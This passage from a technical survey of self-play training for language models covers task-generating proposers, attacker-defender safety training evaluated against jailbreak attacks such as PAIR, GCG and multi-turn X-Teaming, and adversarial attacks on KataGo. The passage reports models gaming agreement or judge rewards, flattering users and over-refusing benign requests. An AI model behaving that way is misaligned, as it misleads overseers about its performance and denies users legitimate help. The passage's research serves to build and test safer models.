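The generated prompts were at least as useful as new human ones on this benchmark, though the difference with DPO is too small to mean much. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the second round of DPO added less with eva (0.3 points) than with human prompts (0.7 points). With RLOO, a method that samples new responses throughout training, eva raised the Arena-Hard score from 52.6% to 62.4%, which Ye and colleagues describe as comparable to training on six times as many human prompts.

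In further experiments with DPO, selecting prompts and rewriting them both helped. A second round on selected prompts without rewriting reached 55.3%, rewriting prompts without selecting them reached 57.5%, and doing both reached 60.1%. Favouring the prompts with the smallest gaps removed most of the benefit, giving only 52.3%.

Over several rounds, eva's prompts became more complex, but they also shifted towards mathematics and coding. A creator guided by gaps in reward produces more prompts on the topics where the reward model's scores vary most. Developers who wanted more training on moral dilemmas would have to ask for them explicitly.

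### One model as challenger and solver

eva starts from human prompts, whereas the method in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* starts from none. The Challenger writes N queries, the Solver answers each one several times, and a reward model scores the answers. The Solver learns from these scores much as in GRPO. The Challenger's advantage for a query is the average score over all the queries minus the average for that one. For example, if the answers to three queries average 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the Challenger's advantages are −0.3, 0 and 0.3.

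This reward is highest for the queries that the Solver answers worst, including impossible ones. A KL penalty is meant to stop the Challenger from writing meaningless text. In the full method, the frozen reference model also gives each exchange a quality score from 0 to 7, with points for a clear instruction, for example, and for a useful, well-written response. Both roles receive this score, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

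Researchers at Meta trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and had GPT-4o compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval. The original model would win about 33% of the time against itself, because ties count separately.

| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting from the GRPO-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the fixed Alpaca prompts | 40.9% | – |
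| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

Self-play without any prompts did about as well as ordinary training on a fixed set. When self-play followed ordinary training, it added 2.2 points if the quality score was used and lost 0.9 points if it wasn't. The largest gain was on Vicuna, a set of open-ended conversational questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. Results got worse on Koala, a set of typical chatbot requests, probably because the Challenger's queries were too orderly. The experiments didn't include a control model that received the extra training on more fixed prompts instead.

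### Collapse without the quality score

In some runs without the quality score, the game eventually degenerated into what the Meta researchers call "adversarial nonsense". Often the Solver answered most queries in Python, even when code clearly didn't help, because the reward model scored this highly. The researchers found that with the quality score, training could continue more or less indefinitely.

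The paper does not report how often runs collapsed, and the quality score may not account for all of the improvement. The Python answers appeared with an older reward model from OpenAssistant, and higher scores from that model did not lead to better benchmark results with any training method. The results in the table come from a newer reward model, with which even self-play without the quality score outperformed the original model.

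The published examples also show the Challenger drifting towards impossible requests. After 500 steps, it generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones, and after 1,000, a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a 12-litre scuba tank. The Solver's answer included a warning that this might be impossible, but still gave a design and put the pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is about 11 times. A reward model that misses such errors would reward the Solver for competent-sounding answers to impossible requests.

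### Filtering the tasks or grounding the reward

The quality score addresses collapse by changing the reward. Another option is to control which tasks enter training. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, which wrote Python programs in one role and predicted their output in the other.

Their filter, which they call a data gate, admits a program only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any program in a readable format enters the training pool. They also varied whether rewards were grounded, meaning based on the program's actual output. Without grounding, each of the solver's 16 answers earned a reward equal to the fraction of the 16 that gave the same output. If 12 gave the same wrong output, each of those earned 0.75, while a lone correct answer earned 0.06. The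 proposer earned more when the solver failed, and without grounding, failure meant disagreeing with the output the proposer had claimed.

They repeated the experiment in a simple made-up language with 15 operators, where the output is always a single integer.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
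| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Grounded | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, the gate mattered far more than the reward. With the gate on, rewarding agreement instead of a match with the true output lowered performance by only 4 points. Every run without the gate collapsed, including those that rewarded only correct answers. The runs that rewarded agreement failed because the solver learned to give the same answer every time. Within about 200 steps, it earned nearly full reward while getting almost everything wrong. The runs that rewarded correct answers failed because the pool filled with programs whose output changes from run to run or depends on details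 such as how Python displays decimals, so the recorded answer was no longer a useful standard.

The results in the simple language support a weaker conclusion. Without the gate, solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement got worse, so grounding did prevent collapse here. Pu and colleagues explain that the language cannot produce ambiguous outputs and so serves the same purpose as the gate. The gate is also a form of grounding, because it runs each program to check whether the task is valid.

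Pu and colleagues were surprised to find that, in Python without the gate, solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer's reward was grounded. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner tasks, so the solver's answers, right or wrong, converge more quickly. But in the simple language, the solver with the grounded proposer ended with higher accuracy, 38% against 18%, so this effect may not be general.

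They also let the gate leak, admitting a fixed share of the invalid programs, in runs where neither reward was grounded. With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test problems barely changed. Test accuracy on predicting outputs fell from 65% with a 20% leak to 0.4% with a 40% leak. With the 40% leak, an average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting value, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the collapse.

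Starting the 5% leak after 150 steps did more damage than having it from the beginning. Accuracy was 48% at step 500, compared with 69% under a strict gate. It is unclear why a later leak should be worse, and the difference may partly reflect variation between runs. Even under a strict gate, learning eventually stalled, and late in training fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. Leaks of up to 20% did not raise that share, so the gate was not the cause. Pu and colleagues attribute the stall to the proposer's limited ability to keep inventing problems of suitable difficulty for the solver.

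### More situations, the same standard

For value alignment, a proposer is attractive mainly because it can cover more situations. A human-written prompt set might contain one user with an unsound business plan. A proposer could add a user who has already quit their job, one who has borrowed the money from a parent, and one who asks only for encouragement. Honest advice differs in each case, and a solver trained on all of them may handle a new one better.

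Models don't produce this variety automatically. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 queries each and measured the effective number of distinct kinds with the Vendi score. Without examples, the most varied set scored 12.0, while a pool of 175 existing instructions scored 20.0. When the prompts drew on the whole pool, the score rose to 29.1. Methods such as *G-Zero* (2026), which trains on open-ended tasks, also penalise the proposer for near-duplicate questions.

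Difficulty is also hard to define without a right answer. A low average score on a moral dilemma may mean that the solver reasons badly, that people disagree about the case, or that the scorer is unreliable. A gate that screens tasks has the same problem. Running a program twice shows whether its output is stable, but no such test shows whether a dilemma is realistic or includes the facts needed to answer it.

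Most importantly, new prompts do not correct the scorer. Flattery made up 96% of answers to the business plan at β = 0.05 under the formula for the optimal policy, and adding other prompts doesn't change the scores of those answers. Real networks generalise, so practice on other prompts might reduce flattery elsewhere if the scorer gets them right, or spread it if the scorer gets them wrong.

A proposer can't distinguish correct scores from wrong ones when the gap between them is the same. The scorer gave the flattering answer 1 and the honest one 0.5, while the correct scores were 0 and 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 either way. eva would choose the prompt equally often in both cases and write more like it, but training would teach flattery with the scorer's scores and honesty with the correct ones. Ye and colleagues assume a fixed, accurate reward model, and they acknowledge that new prompts may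 fall outside the range it was trained on, so that it would need further training.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) retrains the judge on pairs of answers, assuming in advance which answer in each pair is better. It ranks the Solver's answer above the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer. It also ranks an answer assembled from solved subtasks above one written in a single attempt. *J-Zero* improved for at least ten rounds, while the methods it was compared with got worse after two. It beat them by an average of 8 points on open-ended tasks.

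These labels could still reinforce an error. If the Solver has learned to flatter and the Challenger has not, the first rule marks the flattering answer as better and trains the judge to prefer it. Developers could instead ask people to label the prompts where scores differ most. The proposer would then find the cases, but people would still have to supply the standard for judging them.

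## Attacker and defender models

In ordinary safety training, developers collect prompts that got past a model's safeguards, teach the model to refuse them, and wait for people to find new ones. Attacker-defender training combines finding new prompts and teaching the model to refuse them in one run.

### How the game works

The attacker rewrites a plain request without changing its meaning. The rewrite is meant to draw a harmful answer from the defender if the request is harmful, or a refusal if it is benign. The defender receives only the rewritten version. A frozen judge then evaluates both players.

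*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender with shared weights. In each role, the model reasons privately before it writes. A classifier called WildGuard judges whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The outcome reward is zero-sum. The attacker also receives a bonus for keeping the original intent, and both roles receive one for following the required format.

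*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses separate attacker and defender models and alternates between training them. The outcome reward has the same zero-sum form. An ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned the attacker on examples of rewritten requests with the reasoning behind each rewrite.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGame, which also uses separate models but trains both in the same step, with rewards that are not zero-sum. For each request, the attacker writes two versions and the defender writes two responses to each. An LLM judge compares the responses side by side, and both models learn from the winners and losers with a DPO loss. Wen, Paulus and their colleagues avoid shared weights because opposed goals could pull one network in conflicting directions.

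### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to any prompt. Suppose the judge scores an unsafe response below zero and a plain refusal at zero. The defender could score zero against any attacker by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. The attacker's objective is to minimize this score. If some prompt gave the defender an average below zero, the attacker would gain by switching to it, and the players would not be at equilibrium. The defender must therefore average at least zero on every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

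A defender can have a good average score and still occasionally give a very bad response. For example, a defender that scores 0.5 on nine responses out of ten and −1 on the tenth averages 0.35. To rule this out, Wen and colleagues use a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give its best reply to every possible prompt. Such a defender would never give the response that scores −1, because refusing scores higher. Their guarantee therefore covers every response the defender might give.

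Both proofs define "safe" by the judge's score, so a harmful answer that the judge misses counts as safe. The judge's standard also includes decisions about values. Wen and colleagues count responses that their judge, Qwen3Guard, labels "controversial" as harmful, so their defender learns to avoid answers that people might reasonably disagree about.

The choice of judge greatly affects the results. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to about 25% of the plain requests, as judged by either Qwen3Guard or GPT-4o. After MAGIC training, the rate was 1.9% as judged by Qwen3Guard but 13.4% as judged by GPT-4o. This gap doesn't prove that MAGIC exploited Qwen3Guard, because the two tests used different set-ups and Self-RedTeam, which was trained with a different judge, shows a similar gap (4.7% against 19.4%). Liu and colleagues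 have some evidence that their gains carry over between judges. When they tested with WildGuard, 8 of 11 safety measures were better after training with Qwen3Guard than after training with WildGuard itself.

The more serious objection is that a model that refuses everything also satisfies the guarantee. Such a model can even be part of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a helpful answer to a benign request scores 1 and no response to a harmful request scores higher than a refusal. If the attacker sends only harmful requests and the defender refuses everything, the score is always zero and neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The defender loses nothing by refusing benign requests because the attacker never sends any. Requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium rules this out, because the defender must then give its best reply to benign requests too. But this works only if the judge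 scores helpful answers above refusals, and a judge that scores only harm would not.

### Rewarding answers to benign requests

All three systems include benign requests in training and reward the defender for answering them. In Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, the defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its response is harmless, and another depending on whether it refuses when it should. If each amount is one point, the defender's scores are:

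| | Refuses | Gives a harmless answer | Gives a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Benign request | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, a defender that always refuses scores 1 on average, while one that tells them apart scores 2. The attacker's outcome reward is the negative of the defender's score, so the attacker gets a higher reward when it makes benign requests look harmful and the defender refuses them. This gives the defender practice at recognising benign requests.

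The combined score no longer quite fits the assumptions in the proofs. A harmful answer to a benign request scores zero, the same as an unnecessary refusal. Developers can prevent this tie by giving harm more weight than refusal.

The rewards also reflect different ideas of a good response to a harmful request. In the table, a harmless answer that offers a safe alternative scores 0 if the classifier doesn't count it as a refusal, while a flat refusal scores 2. AdvGame's judge is instructed to give a flat refusal 3 to 5 points out of 10 and an excellent deflection 8 to 10. Paulus and colleagues use "deflection" for a response that engages with the user but steers towards safe information. A person in distress who asks for something dangerous might therefore get only a refusal from one defender and an offer of help from another. But AdvGame's instructions also allow 6 or 7 points, more than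 a refusal gets, for a response that leaks minor operational details.

Two benchmarks measure how often a model answers benign requests. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests written in the style of an attack, and XSTest includes ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Linux process. The table gives the share of these requests that each model answered before and after training. The evaluations used different judges, so the changes within a row are more reliable than comparisons between systems.

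| System and model | WildJailbreak, benign requests | XSTest, benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2% → 96.8% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
| MAGIC, Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% → 96.8% | 90.8% → 93.2% |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0% → 94.4% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| AdvGame, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.8% → 69.9% | 84.4% → 88.0% |

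The rewards mostly worked, except that AdvGame's Llama defender refused 30% of the harmless requests that looked like attacks. Paulus and colleagues think this happened because the Llama attacker was too weak to write convincing benign decoys, so the defender got little training on them. When they trained a Llama model using Self-RedTeam's public code, it answered only 72.8% of these requests, although Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for their own version. Over-refusal evidently depends a lot on the details of training and evaluation.

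A low attack success rate means little without knowing how often the model answers benign requests. Paulus and colleagues also tested LifelongSA, an earlier method that trains an attacker and a defender in alternation. Its defender gave harmful answers to 0.1% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests but answered only 11.2% of the benign ones.

### Why an attacker might settle for gibberish

A zero-sum reward pays the attacker for anything that lowers the defender's score, whether or not it does any harm. Suppose AdvGame's judge gives a good deflection 9 points and gives both a harmful answer and gibberish none. The attacker's reward for a harmful request would then be:

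| Defender's response | Defender's score | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker gets as much reward for provoking gibberish as for getting a harmful answer, and confusing a model may be much easier than persuading it to answer harmfully. The defender would then train on confusing text and learn little about resisting real attacks.

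AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as benign or a benign request as harmful. The attacker's reward rises the more fully the defender complies with a harmful request, or the better the defender deflects a benign one. A gibberish response counts as neither compliance nor deflection. An attacker's rewrite that changes the meaning of the original request always ranks below one that keeps it.

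How serious this problem is depends on the judge. Self-RedTeam's classifiers would probably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. According to the earlier table, gibberish would then lower the defender's score on a harmful request from 2 to 0, while a harmful answer would lower it to −2. On a benign request, gibberish would get the defender full marks. The attacker would therefore still do best by provoking harmful answers.

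Paulus and colleagues do not report a version of AdvGame with a zero-sum reward, so the effect of this change alone is unknown. They did train a version with GRPO that is closer to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its separate weights and rewards that are not zero-sum. The table shows attack success for Qwen2.5-7B, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The HarmBench and WildJailbreak prompts are attacks that disguise a harmful request, and DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts found in the wild.

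| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

On HarmBench and DAN, most of AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam appeared only in the full version, so it can't come from separate weights and the new rewards alone.

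### How much an adapting attacker adds

Self-play most clearly benefits the attacker. Liu and colleagues found that self-play in Self-RedTeam produced attacks 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those from an attacker trained against a static defender. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks on the static defender, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play. Game theory predicts this, because an attacker can keep exploiting the same weakness in a static defender. A defender that learns removes the weakness, so the attacker has to find another.

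More varied attacks should also produce a better defender. Liu and colleagues tested this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by training one defender through self-play and another on a fixed set of attacks. Both also had extra fine-tuning to preserve their conversational ability. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 74.2% to 37.2% with self-play and to 50.5% with the fixed attacks. On HarmBench, attack success was 6.4% with self-play and 8.4% with the fixed attacks, and on DAN the two were almost equal. The self-play defender answered slightly fewer of WildJailbreak's benign requests, 96.9% compared with 98.8%.

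Wen and colleagues got a different result when they froze MAGIC's attacker after its initial fine-tuning:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Benign requests answered, WildJailbreak | Benign requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
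| Attacker that keeps learning | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The defender that faced a frozen attacker gave fewer harmful answers than the one trained with the full method, but refused more benign requests. It was also worse at following ordinary instructions, with a win rate of 23.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 compared with 33.2% for the full method. So in MAGIC, the adapting attacker mainly helped the defender tell harmful requests from benign ones.

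AdvGame's ablations test its other design choices by removing or replacing one part of the method at a time. All use Qwen2.5-7B, and the table again shows attack success.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaged models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

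The fixed attacker learned to write in the required format but not to attack more effectively. Attack success on WildJailbreak was about twice as high as with the full method, but on HarmBench it hardly changed. Training with a fixed attacker still achieved 82% to 99% of the full method's improvement over the original model. An adapting attacker helped, but less than either the form of the judge or the averaging.

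In the full method, the judge compares two responses and picks the better one. In the point-wise version, it scores each response alone, and the response with the higher score wins. Training with the point-wise judge produced better logged scores but worse benchmark results. Paulus and colleagues suspect reward hacking, and saw a similar rise in scores when they used a smaller judge.

The averaged models are running averages of the attacker's and defender's weights over recent training steps. In the full method, they generate the prompts and responses that both players learn from, which seems to keep either player from changing too much in response to the other's latest update. Averaging worked poorly in the GRPO version, where it raised attack success from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak. DPO is better suited to learning from text that a slightly different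 model wrote.

The ablations may not carry over to other models. With Llama, even the full method only lowered attack success on DAN from 49.3% to 42.0%. The benchmarks consist of fixed prompts, so they may miss much of what a defender gains from training against an attacker that adapts.

### Testing a defender with a fresh opponent

A defender that resists known attacks may still fail against new ones. To estimate its exploitability, researchers can freeze the finished defender, train a new attacker against it and measure how often the attacker succeeds. The result is a lower bound, since a better attacker might succeed more often.

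The attacker from the original training run can't replace this test, because a fall in its success rate may mean that the defender has become robust or only that the attacker has stopped finding new kinds of attack. Wen and colleagues matched attackers and defenders from different stages of one run and found that the contest gradually stabilised. They describe this as an equilibrium, but a new attacker might still find a weakness that none of the attackers in that run had tried to exploit.

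This happened in Go, which should favour self-play because it has no judge to exploit and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how far this holds in practice by freezing KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and training adversaries to beat it.

An ordinary self-play program plans ahead by using its own network to predict its opponent's moves. The adversaries instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, although they had no access to its weights. They started from random weights and played early versions of KataGo before stronger ones.

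One adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, choosing its moves without looking ahead. Training the adversary took only 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

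Next they trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the program without search, and 95.7% of games when the program searched enough to be much stronger than any human. It learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then captured. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was usually above 99% for most of the game, often until the move before the capture. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games against an unpatched version that searched so much that a move would take over an hour on a good home computer.

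Both adversaries beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. Self-play had prepared KataGo for opponents that play like KataGo, but not for a strategy that no such opponent would use.

KataGo's developers then started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The existing adversary won none of 50 games against a later version that used a little search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of 400 games against that version with a slightly different form of the ring attack, even though the program now searched much more. The extra training took more compute for each point of win rate than the original attack had, so the researchers think that much more adversarial training might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical.

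In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. But language models have some disadvantages that KataGo doesn't, since an attacker can write almost anything and the judge that trains the defender makes mistakes.

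Paulus and colleagues used attacks that adapt to the model under test, but they did not train a new attacker against their finished defender. PAIR and TAP repeatedly revise readable prompts based on the model's replies. GCG uses the model's weights to search for effective text, which need not be readable. The team also let AdvGame's own attacker try ten prompts per request and counted a success if any worked. The table shows attack success on HarmBench for Qwen2.5-7B.

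| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

AdvGame was much harder to attack with readable prompts, the only kind it trained on, but it did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG. All four attacks succeeded more often than the fixed HarmBench prompts, which succeeded 4.7% of the time. The 11.3% in the last row comes from the least demanding test, because the defender had trained against that same attacker. In the equivalent test in Go, KataGo looked safe until the adversary trained further.

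Attacks spread over a conversation are even harder to resist. Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam with X-Teaming, in which other models plan and carry out an attack over several turns. Attack success against Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 88% to 80%. Wen and colleagues report that MAGIC lowered attack success from 94.9% to 85.4%, counting an attack as successful if any of ten approaches worked.

Among the Llama models, the version of AdvGame trained with GRPO was the most robust, with attack success between 4.2% and 9.4% in the same four tests. But it answered only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's benign requests, so much of this robustness may come from a general tendency to refuse.

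## Shared or separate weights, and the order of updates

When two players learn at once, each player's update changes the problem the other is solving. Training can then cycle or get steadily worse, even if every update is right for the player that makes it. The risk depends partly on whether the players update together or take turns, and on whether they share weights.

### A game with two numbers

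The difficulty appears even in a very small game, where one player chooses a number x to make the product xy low and the other chooses y to make it high. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, because when either number is zero, changing the other doesn't change the product. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) used this game in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* to explain why generative adversarial networks (GANs) are hard to train. In a GAN, a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.

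The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. With a step size of η, the players' updates are therefore

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx

If y is frozen at 1 and η is 0.1, every step lowers the product by 0.1, so a single learner makes steady progress. If both players learn, starting from x = 1 and y = 0, y rises because x is positive. Once y is positive, x starts to fall, and when x drops below zero, y falls too. x and y keep circling the equilibrium, and the order of the updates determines whether they drift away from it.

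In simultaneous training, both players use the old values. The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% a step and the distance by about 0.5%, which adds up to 64% in 100 steps. Each step is at right angles to the line joining the players to the equilibrium, so it always ends slightly further out.

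In alternating training, x moves first and y responds to the new value x′ = x − ηy, so y′ = y + ηx′. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. Substituting for y′ turns x′² + y′² − ηx′y′ into x′² + y² + ηx′y, and then substituting for x′ gives x² + y² − ηxy. With η = 0.1, the last term is at most 5% of x² + y². Players who start at a distance of 1 from the origin stay between about 0.98 and 1.03 from it, circling it every 63 steps and never settling. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves a similar result for a broader class of zero-sum games.

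A pull towards the origin can make even the simultaneous version converge. With a pull of strength λ, the updates are

x ← x − η(y + λx) and y ← y + η(x − λy)

and each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηλ)² + η². If η and λ are both 0.1, this is 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, so the distance shrinks by about 0.5% a step.

Gidel and colleagues recommend another remedy, extrapolation, in which both players take a trial step, calculate the gradients there, and then apply those gradients from where they started. The trial value of y is y + ηx, so the update for x is x − η(y + ηx). The added ηx term acts as a pull of strength η towards the equilibrium, although neither player needs to know where the equilibrium is. The method needs two gradient calculations per update, or one if the players reuse the previous trial gradient.

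| Updates, starting at a distance of 1 | Squared distance, each step | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, 100 steps of 0.1 | × 1.01 | 1.64 |
| Simultaneous, 400 steps of 0.025 | × 1.000625 | 1.13 |
| Alternating, 100 steps of 0.1 | No trend | Between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Simultaneous with a pull of 0.1, 100 steps of 0.1 | × 0.9901 | 0.61 |
| Extrapolation, 100 steps of 0.1 | × 0.9901 | 0.61 |

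### The same remedies in language models

The KL penalty is the closest equivalent of the pull, but it pulls towards the reference model because the equilibrium is unknown. In the toy game, a pull of strength 0.1 towards a point one unit from the equilibrium makes the players settle about 0.1 from the equilibrium. This bias remains in Nash-MD, and MPO is designed to remove it. The pull also has to be strong enough for the step size, and with λ = 0.1 the simultaneous game converges only if η is below about 0.198.

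SPIN trains a model to prefer human answers to its own earlier ones, using the previous version of the model as the reference. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) tests a second penalty, for moving away from the base model. It replaces the reference with a blend of the two models, proportional to π_previous^α × π_base^(1−α). With α below 0.8, the model stayed so close to the base that it hardly improved, so the paper reports results for α = 0.95. The extra penalty helped on some kinds of task.

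A lower learning rate slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. In the table, cutting the step size to a quarter and taking four times as many steps reduces the growth from 64% to 13%. Kenton and colleagues made the same cut in their debate experiments. In the toy game, a lower rate produces convergence only when combined with something like a pull, which can be weak if the steps are small enough.

In alternating training, the players are still circling after 1,000 steps, but their average positions are close to the equilibrium. Each step changes x by −ηy, so the sum of all the values of y so far is the total fall in x divided by η. Since x never falls by much more than 2, that sum is at most about 20, and the average of y is at most about 0.02. In simultaneous training, x and y are about 145 times as far from the equilibrium after 1,000 steps as at the start, so averaging doesn't help.

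This result is about keeping the average once training is over, so it doesn't justify using averages as opponents during training. If each player responds to a running average of the other, with a tenth of the average replaced every step, both react to outdated positions. The distance then eventually grows by about 3% a step, six times faster than without averaging. AdvGame used averaged models to generate its training text, which helped greatly in its DPO version but hurt in its GRPO version, so the toy game can't explain AdvGame's success. Averaging the weights of two networks is also not the same as mixing their behaviour, because a network's output isn't proportional to its weights.

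Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, has each player respond to the average of all the opponent's past strategies. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent currently throws only rock. A player trained on that opponent learns to throw paper and may forget how to beat scissors, but a pool of older opponents still includes some that throw scissors. In zero-sum games with a finite number of moves, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium, although their current strategies may keep switching.

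SPIN's published code already does something similar by drawing the losing answers equally from the last two versions of the model. Alami and colleagues tested this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Over three rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 46.6 to 46.7 with one past version and from 46.7 to 47.6 with two. Using every past version slightly improved writing and slightly worsened reasoning. These differences are small, and the benchmarks measure ability rather than stability. Prover-verifier training also keeps old opponents, but it was still unstable with the smallest verifier.

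People who train GANs mostly alternate updates, even though much of the theory is about simultaneous updates, according to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021). But when language models are trained in alternation, each player often takes many steps before the other moves, so it can move too far in response to an opponent that is about to change. In the toy game, n steps of size η against a frozen opponent equal one step of size nη, and the players stay within bounds only if nη is below 2. With steps of 0.1, the players still circle the equilibrium when each takes 10 steps per turn, but with 30 steps their distance from it grows almost sevenfold every round.

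### What the toy game leaves out

Updates in the toy game use exact slopes, whereas a language model's updates use estimates from a few sampled responses. The toy game's payoffs are also linear, so nothing slows the players as they move away from the equilibrium. But a policy's probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, and clipping limits each update. Real games may also have many equilibria, or none that training can reach.

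Circling may matter less for language models than the toy game suggests. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles in debate training. Task-setting self-play did collapse, but the cause was invalid tasks entering the training pool, which a smaller step size would not have prevented. Even a stable algorithm can converge to an equilibrium where both debaters exploit the judge.

### One network in two roles

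A small change to the toy game shows a complication of sharing weights. Suppose one list of weights w produces both numbers. The output is x = u·w with the first role's prompt and y = v·w with the second's, where u and v are unit vectors that depend on the prompts. The full gradient of xy with respect to w is yu + xv. One player's update moves the weights against this gradient and the other's moves them along it by the same amount, so the two updates cancel exactly, whatever the prompts are.

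Training works because it credits each role only for its own output. The first role then contributes −ηyu to the weight update and the second contributes +ηxv, which don't generally cancel. Their interference depends on the overlap between the two directions, c = u·v. If c = 0, the game is identical to one with separate weights. If c = 1, the two roles always output the same number and the weights never move. In between, the squared distance grows on average by a factor of 1 + η²(1 − c²) a step. With an overlap of 0.9, the spiral grows only about a fifth as fast, but the overlap also slows both roles, so a lap takes 144 steps instead of 63.

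For an attacker that writes prompt a and a defender that writes response d, the combined update is

E[r(a, d) (∇ log π(d | a) − ∇ log π(a))]

where r is the defender's reward and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the shared weights. The first term changes only the probability of the defender's text, and the second only that of the attacker's. If training credited both roles for both texts, each term would appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the total would be zero.

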